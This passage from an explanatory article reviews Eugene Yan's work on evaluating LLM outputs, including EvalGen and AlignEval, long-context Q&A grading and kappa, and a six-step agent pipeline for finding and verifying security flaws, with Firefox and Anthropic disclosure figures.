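EvalGen matched or outperformed SPADE with fewer checks, and it used only 16 graded outputs per task, while SPADE had all the graded outputs. Part of the advantage came from leaving out unnecessary checks, such as one for a neutral tone in medical notes. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of the researchers had graded the outputs, so a developer who is less sure what to look for might get worse results.

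Neither system was good enough to trust alone. On the medical task, EvalGen's checks missed 18 of the 27 bad outputs. They would have flagged about nine bad outputs and six good ones, which is a precision of 60%, not the 90% in Summify's table.

### Why people's criteria change

Shankar and colleagues also watched nine practitioners use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, but the nine were split on whether the finished checks aligned with their grades. On a seven-point scale, four gave scores above the midpoint, four gave scores below it, and one chose the midpoint.

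The main reason was that the participants were still working out their own standards. The researchers called this "criteria drift." Participants added criteria when they met unexpected kinds of failure, and they reinterpreted existing criteria as they saw more outputs. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

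In another case, participants meant different things when they asked for no hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the "#" character. This check suited the second person, but no amount of grading could make it suit the first.

People therefore need criteria to grade, but they discover many of them while grading. The researchers doubt that more time would solve this, because people were adapting their standards to whatever the model produced, but the sessions were too short to test that. Drift isn't always an improvement. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may be realistic for tweets, but a ban on personal information in medical notes shouldn't be relaxed just because the model often breaks it.

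Drift also complicates Yan's argument from June. If a team's standards change after it has labelled 2,000 examples, it may have to relabel them before it can retrain its classifier. The labels may not even reflect the graders' honest opinions. One participant twice gave a failing grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Latent Space Notes records a remark about this from the Paper Club session, where Yan preferred individual examples to aggregate scores and quoted Jeff Bezos on trusting anecdotes when they disagree with the data.

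### What Yan built from it

At the same session, Yan demonstrated his own prototype, which he released in October. The app, which he describes in *AlignEval*, makes users label data before they write any criteria. In EvalGen, grading first was optional, and only two of the nine participants chose to do it. Another participant said afterwards that the tool should force everyone to look at 20 examples.

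In AlignEval, the user reads an input and an output and marks the output as a pass or a fail. After 20 labels, the user can write a criterion and run a judge, and the app reports the judge's precision and recall against the labels. Yan thought 20 was too few and recommended 50 to 100. With 50 labels, the app can also try to improve the judge automatically. It tries changes on half the labels and tests the best version on the other half.

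In Yan's example, the judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.571 to 0.722 on the first half, and the improved judge scored 0.727 on the second. The close match is encouraging, but each half had only 25 examples. If about 12 of those were failures, catching one more would raise the score by about 0.05. Yan warned that the two scores sometimes diverge because the judge fits the first half too closely.

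The app's simplicity has a drawback. Yan advised users to label with an open mind and then write a criterion that covers a single dimension. If a user fails one summary for inventing a fact and another for being dull, a judge that checks only for invented facts will seem to have missed the second. Yan's sample data avoids this problem because each of its 50 news articles comes with one consistent and one inconsistent summary. But half of those summaries are bad, so a judge will have much higher precision on them than on live outputs with a defect rate of 5–10%.

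AlignEval runs on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They were among the cheapest models available, and Yan considered them good enough for pass-or-fail judgements. In June he had preferred to train a classifier. He later wrote *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, in which the first step is to label a small dataset and the second is to align an LLM judge.

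## 2025 and 2026: testing answers about long documents and verifying security flaws

In July 2025 Yan turned to the harder task of grading answers about documents as long as a novel. He had been thinking about it since building a website called AI Reading Club, according to his newsletter *Evals for Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*. He presented his methods at the Paper Club session *Evals for long-context Q&A (ft. Eugene Yan) + Ernie 4.5 Technical Report*, working from his article *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*.

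Long documents contain more irrelevant detail than short ones, and the evidence for one answer may be spread across several chapters. A model may have to combine passages from several Harry Potter books to say which horcruxes Dumbledore destroyed. Other questions, such as what a thesis is mainly about, have no single passage that contains the answer.

### Faithful answers and helpful answers

Yan graded answers on two dimensions, faithfulness and helpfulness. A faithful answer relies only on the document, which doesn't always make it correct. If a novel changes the outcome of the Second World War, a faithful answer reports the novel's version. A helpful answer is relevant, comprehensive and concise, though a comprehensive answer is harder to keep concise. If a tenant asks what happens after a missed payment, "Clause 4.2 addresses missed payments" is faithful but unhelpful.

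These criteria leave out at least one thing readers care about, which is avoiding spoilers. An answer can be faithful, relevant, comprehensive and concise and still give away the plot. Yan said that keeping spoilers out of answers about books and films was one of his biggest headaches, because models' helpfulness leads them to reveal what happens.

His favourite test was a question that the document can't answer, such as what Gandalf did in the final battle at Hogwarts. Gandalf is a character in *The Lord of the Rings*, so the model should say that he wasn't there. Yan suggested it might also ask whether the user meant Dumbledore, but Dumbledore was dead by then, so follow-up questions need checking too. He used three labels: the model invents an answer, correctly declines, or declines although the answer is in the document. The test set also needs questions that the document does answer,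 because the last error can occur only on those, and a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unanswerable ones.

Yan recommended grading faithfulness in more detail by splitting an answer into claims and checking each against the document. This goes further than the sentence-by-sentence check he had described in 2023, because one sentence can make several claims. His example was an answer stating that a tenant had breached a lease by missing three payments, letting the insurance lapse and subletting without permission. If the document supports two of those three claims, the answer scores 67%.

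His split leaves out the most important claim, that these acts breached the lease. All three claims could be true even if the landlord had agreed to late payment and waived the insurance, so a checker should test the conclusion too. The score also counts every claim equally, although Yan wrote that errors about critical details should weigh differently from errors about minor ones. In the session he preferred to start with a simple label of faithful or unfaithful.

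### Agreement beyond chance

Helpfulness can't be checked against a source text, so Yan compared answers in pairs. The team changes its prompt or retrieval, generates new answers, and asks people whether they prefer the old or new answer in each pair. He thought this worked better than scores from 1 to 5 because one person's 3 may be another's 4. With a couple of hundred of these preferences, the team can adjust an LLM judge until it tends to agree with them.

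Yan measured the match with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose that a judge and a person each choose the left-hand answer half the time. Choosing at random, they would agree on 50% of pairs. If they actually agree on 75%,

$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.5$$

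Yan called a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 "pretty good". Kappa can also be used to spot a judge that passes everything, because such a judge scores 0 no matter how often it agrees with people.

A couple of hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of kappa. With 200 pairs and 75% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which puts kappa between 0.38 and 0.62, slightly wider than Yan's range. He also advised comparing the judge's kappa with the kappa between two people. That is more useful than a fixed target, since a team can't expect a judge to agree with people much better than people agree with each other.

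### Two changes of view

In 2023 Yan warned that models overlook evidence in the middle of their input. Two years later, he said he no longer saw this in his own tests, though he still thought it worth checking. He named no models and gave no scores. The check he recommended was also weak. For a 100-page document, he would write one question from the first 25 pages, another from the first 50 and another from the first 75, so the evidence for all three could be on page 10. If he ran his own tests this way, they could have missed a real weakness. Questions from separate blocks of pages would isolate the effect of position.

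Other tests suggest that the problem had changed more than it had disappeared. NovelQA, a 2024 benchmark that Yan reviewed in the article, uses novels that often exceed 200,000 tokens, and models did worse when the evidence came after the first 100,000. Chroma, which sells retrieval software, tested 18 models on tasks of constant difficulty and found that performance became uneven as the input grew. Neither result directly contradicts Yan, because length and position are different, but both are reasons to test long inputs. He nonetheless offered the "hot take" that a single long document may need no retrieval. Results from Loong, another benchmark in his article, support this for questions with evidence scattered over several documents, where adding retrieval made results worse.

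Yan, who had been unsure about LLM judges in June 2024, now doubted that human labels were still the gold standard. He said that people's labels are "very noisy", while a judge's errors are at least consistent, so a developer can correct them by changing the prompt. He still wanted a small set of human labels to calibrate the judge.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because random errors shrink when several people grade the same answer. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. Running a biased judge three times doesn't remove its bias, and the team needs reliable human labels to detect it. A judge's consistency is most useful after calibration, when a team has thousands of answers to grade and wants to hold every version of its product to the same standard.

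### When users leave the test set

swyx was not convinced that calibration would last. He accepted that a team could use a judge to go beyond its golden dataset, the examples people had labelled, but found this unsatisfying "because it's so easy to get out of distribution". In other words, users soon ask things that the dataset doesn't resemble. Yan agreed that the examples had to be fairly representative. He thought the drift would be slower than in online shopping, where new products arrive constantly, because language and concepts change less. A new law might require fresh examples, but that happens only now and then.

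Yan's comparison covers changes in the subject matter, but a judge must also recognise the errors of the system it grades. A new model may make mistakes that the old one never made, and labels on the old model's answers are little help in testing whether the judge will catch them. A change of model is therefore as good a reason to label new examples as a change in the law.

An attendee asked about users who ask the wrong question. Yan knew how to handle this in shopping, where someone who types "iPhone" may want a case, and their clicks and purchases eventually show this. For questions about documents he said, "I don't know how to think about that right now." The attendee had worked on such a chatbot and said that scores on direct measures of its answers fell while users became more satisfied. A faithful and relevant answer to the literal question would pass Yan's tests and still miss what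 the person needed. The attendee proposed grouping questions by what users are usually trying to find out, and Yan added that a team could prepare those questions in advance or put them in the prompt.

A month earlier, Yan had given his other talk of that summer, a World's Fair keynote on recommendation systems. In *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs*, Yan (2025) described how the jobs site Indeed tried to filter bad matches from its emails. GPT-4 identified them with about 90% precision and recall but took 32 seconds, and even a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 took 6.7 seconds. Indeed therefore used the fine-tuned model's outputs to train a small, fast classifier. Applications rose by about 4% and unsubscriptions fell by about 5%. The case partly settles Yan's 2024 argument with Shankar, since an LLM can supply the labels that make a classifier expensive to build. Yan also covered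 item IDs that encode a video's content, so that new uploads can be recommended without a viewing history, and single models that serve several recommendation tasks.

### Six steps for finding and fixing flaws

At the 2026 World's Fair, Yan explained how security teams were finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. Most teams had arrived at roughly the same process, he said:

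1. **Threat model.** The team writes down what the system must protect, who can reach it and which dangers matter. A model can draft this from code and past fixes, then interview the people who run the system.
2. **Sandbox.** The team builds an isolated copy of the system where agents can test suspected flaws without touching real data.
3. **Discovery.** An agent looks for possible flaws.
4. **Verification.** A separate agent tests whether each one is real.
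5. **Triage.** The team removes duplicates and ranks the rest by impact and likelihood.
6. **Patching.** An agent writes a fix. The earlier test must now fail, the existing software tests must still pass, a fresh agent attacks the new code, and a person approves the result.

The threat model supplies facts that aren't in the code. In Yan's invented example, an agent rated a flaw in an order-lookup service as highly likely to be exploited. A reviewer lowered the rating to unlikely because a firewall protected the service and only warehouse staff used it. The team recorded both facts for the next scan.

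Yan told the audience that if they squinted, the process looked like a machine learning pipeline with recall, precision, ranking and feedback.

### Why a sceptical second agent helps

Discovery aims for recall and verification for precision. Yan warned that an agent asked to do both may "self-censor", dropping suspicions that it can't immediately defend. A separate agent should therefore verify each suspected flaw without seeing the first agent's reasoning, which might persuade it. It should start by assuming that the report is false.

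Invented numbers show what a team can gain. Suppose that some code contains 60 real flaws, and that the verifier rejects 45 of discovery's 50 false alarms but also 2 of its 50 real finds:

| Process | Reports | Real flaws among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious agent | 40 | 36 | 90% | 60% |
| Discovery alone | 100 | 50 | 50% | 83% |
| Discovery, then verification | 53 | 48 | 91% | 80% |

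The two-agent process is about as precise as the cautious agent and finds a third more flaws. Verification can't recover flaws that discovery missed, so discovery has to report possible flaws even when they are uncertain.

The verifier also has better evidence than an LLM judge reading a summary, because it can run a test in the sandbox to see whether the flaw exists. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports a similar benefit from reproducible tests. When Mozilla had older models such as GPT-4 read the browser's code for flaws, false alarms made the method impractical. Agents that wrote and ran tests could discard suspected flaws they couldn't reproduce.

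Yan said that a good threat model raised the "true positive rate" to 90%, and that a team that gave its agent tools for querying the system and reading its logs reached almost 100%. In machine learning, "true positive rate" normally means recall, but nobody can calculate recall without knowing how many flaws the code contains, so Yan appears to have meant precision. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses the term that way for its own scans, defining it as the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirm as real.

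Neither figure shows how many real flaws the teams missed, and the team with near-100% precision may have reached it by discarding some. According to AI Engineer's written version, the 90% came from one team's experience, with no controlled comparison, and Yan gave no sample size for the near-100% result. That result also complicates his advice, because the team's agent verified findings while still searching.

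### Checking the Firefox numbers and the funnel

Yan's evidence that AI had changed security work came largely from Firefox. He said Mozilla had fixed about 20 security bugs a month in 2025, then 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and about 400 in April. He credited 271 of April's fixes, around two-thirds, to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations.

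Most of this is accurate. Mozilla counts 423 fixes in April, about 20 times the 2025 average of 21.5 given in Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Yan's statement that the number "seven X'd" in April is correct only when compared with February's 60. April's count was about six times March's 70. His figure of two-thirds for the model's share is slightly low, because the 271 fixes cover only one release, Firefox 150. Mozilla also attributes roughly a third of another 111 fixes to the same model, so its share is about 73%.

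Mozilla attributes the jump to both better models and its own improved methods for directing them, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but it generally doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit a bug in practice. Instead, it assumes that certain kinds of crash are dangerous and spends the time on fixes.

Yan then showed a funnel from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects: 23,000 candidate flaws, 6,200 rated high or critical, 1,600 reported to the projects' maintainers and about 100 patched. He rounded the numbers fairly, as Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives 23,019 and 6,202 for the first two, and the dashboard quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) gave 1,596 and 97 for the last two on 22 May.

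However, the 1,600 reports are not a subset of the 6,200 serious candidates. They include flaws of every severity, so the figures belong in two separate columns:

| Stage, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 14% |

Maintainers had patched serious flaws at more than twice the overall rate, a difference that Yan's single funnel doesn't show. The severity ratings are uncertain, though. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. About 70% of the reports in Yan's funnel (1,129) went out without the outside human review that Anthropic gave the rest. Anthropic says it skips this review when maintainers ask it to.

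A low number of patches after a few weeks is weak evidence of a bottleneck, because Anthropic was still early in its usual 90-day disclosure period. The later figures are stronger evidence. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629, or 12%. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Anthropic reports that users of its Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

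### Had finding flaws only just become easy?

Yan said that finding vulnerabilities was now "quite straightforward" and that verification, triage and patching had become the bottleneck. He was describing his employer's model and repeating his employer's conclusion, so outside evidence is important.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Epoch AI therefore judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, but it found a clear gain in showing how a known flaw could be exploited, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

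The best counterexample is curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, a precision of 20%. This is far below the figures in Yan's talk, though five reports is a very small sample. Precision depends on the code as well as the model, because software that others have already cleaned up has fewer real flaws left to find.

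Epoch AI's review is stronger evidence against a sudden leap in discovery than against Yan's practical advice. If earlier models were already good at finding flaws, teams had even more reason to prepare for the work that follows discovery. The clearest improvements also help with that work. A model that can demonstrate a flaw produces fewer false alarms for people to investigate, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was also better at judging severity.

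### What is left for the engineer

A company can pay for more scanning, but Yan said that "human attention doesn't scale". Security teams that report every real flaw, however minor, lose the trust of product engineers. He advised reporting the ten or twenty most serious flaws, each with a proposed patch, and having product and security engineers agree in writing on what counts as serious. He knew of few companies that had fully automated the review of security patches.

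Yan also told the audience, without polling them, that very few of them still wrote code by hand. His own workplace fits that description. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May. According to Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), companies had built their planning processes around the cost of engineers' time. In Yan's account, the scarce part of that time is now spent judging and approving agents' work.

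Latent Space's *5 Trends That Defined AI Engineering at World's Fair 2026* (2026) describes the wider role in similar terms. In 2023 AI mostly completed a programmer's next few lines, but coding agents now edit several files, run tests and correct their own errors. Engineers increasingly work in an "outer loop", setting direction and checking results while agents do the editing and testing. The article lists evaluating outputs among the field's established practices, two years after Husain complained that swyx's diagram had left evals out. It also treats the job title as nearly irrelevant, because ordinary software development is adopting the same practices.

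Speakers at the conference disagreed about how far to take this. Dex Horthy of HumanLayer argued in a debate on autonomous loops that "the hype is outrunning the discipline". Pauline Brunet of Cursor, which makes a coding agent, said that AI use at large companies was still concentrated among early adopters. Yan's remark about handwritten code probably applies more to the people in that room than to engineers in general.
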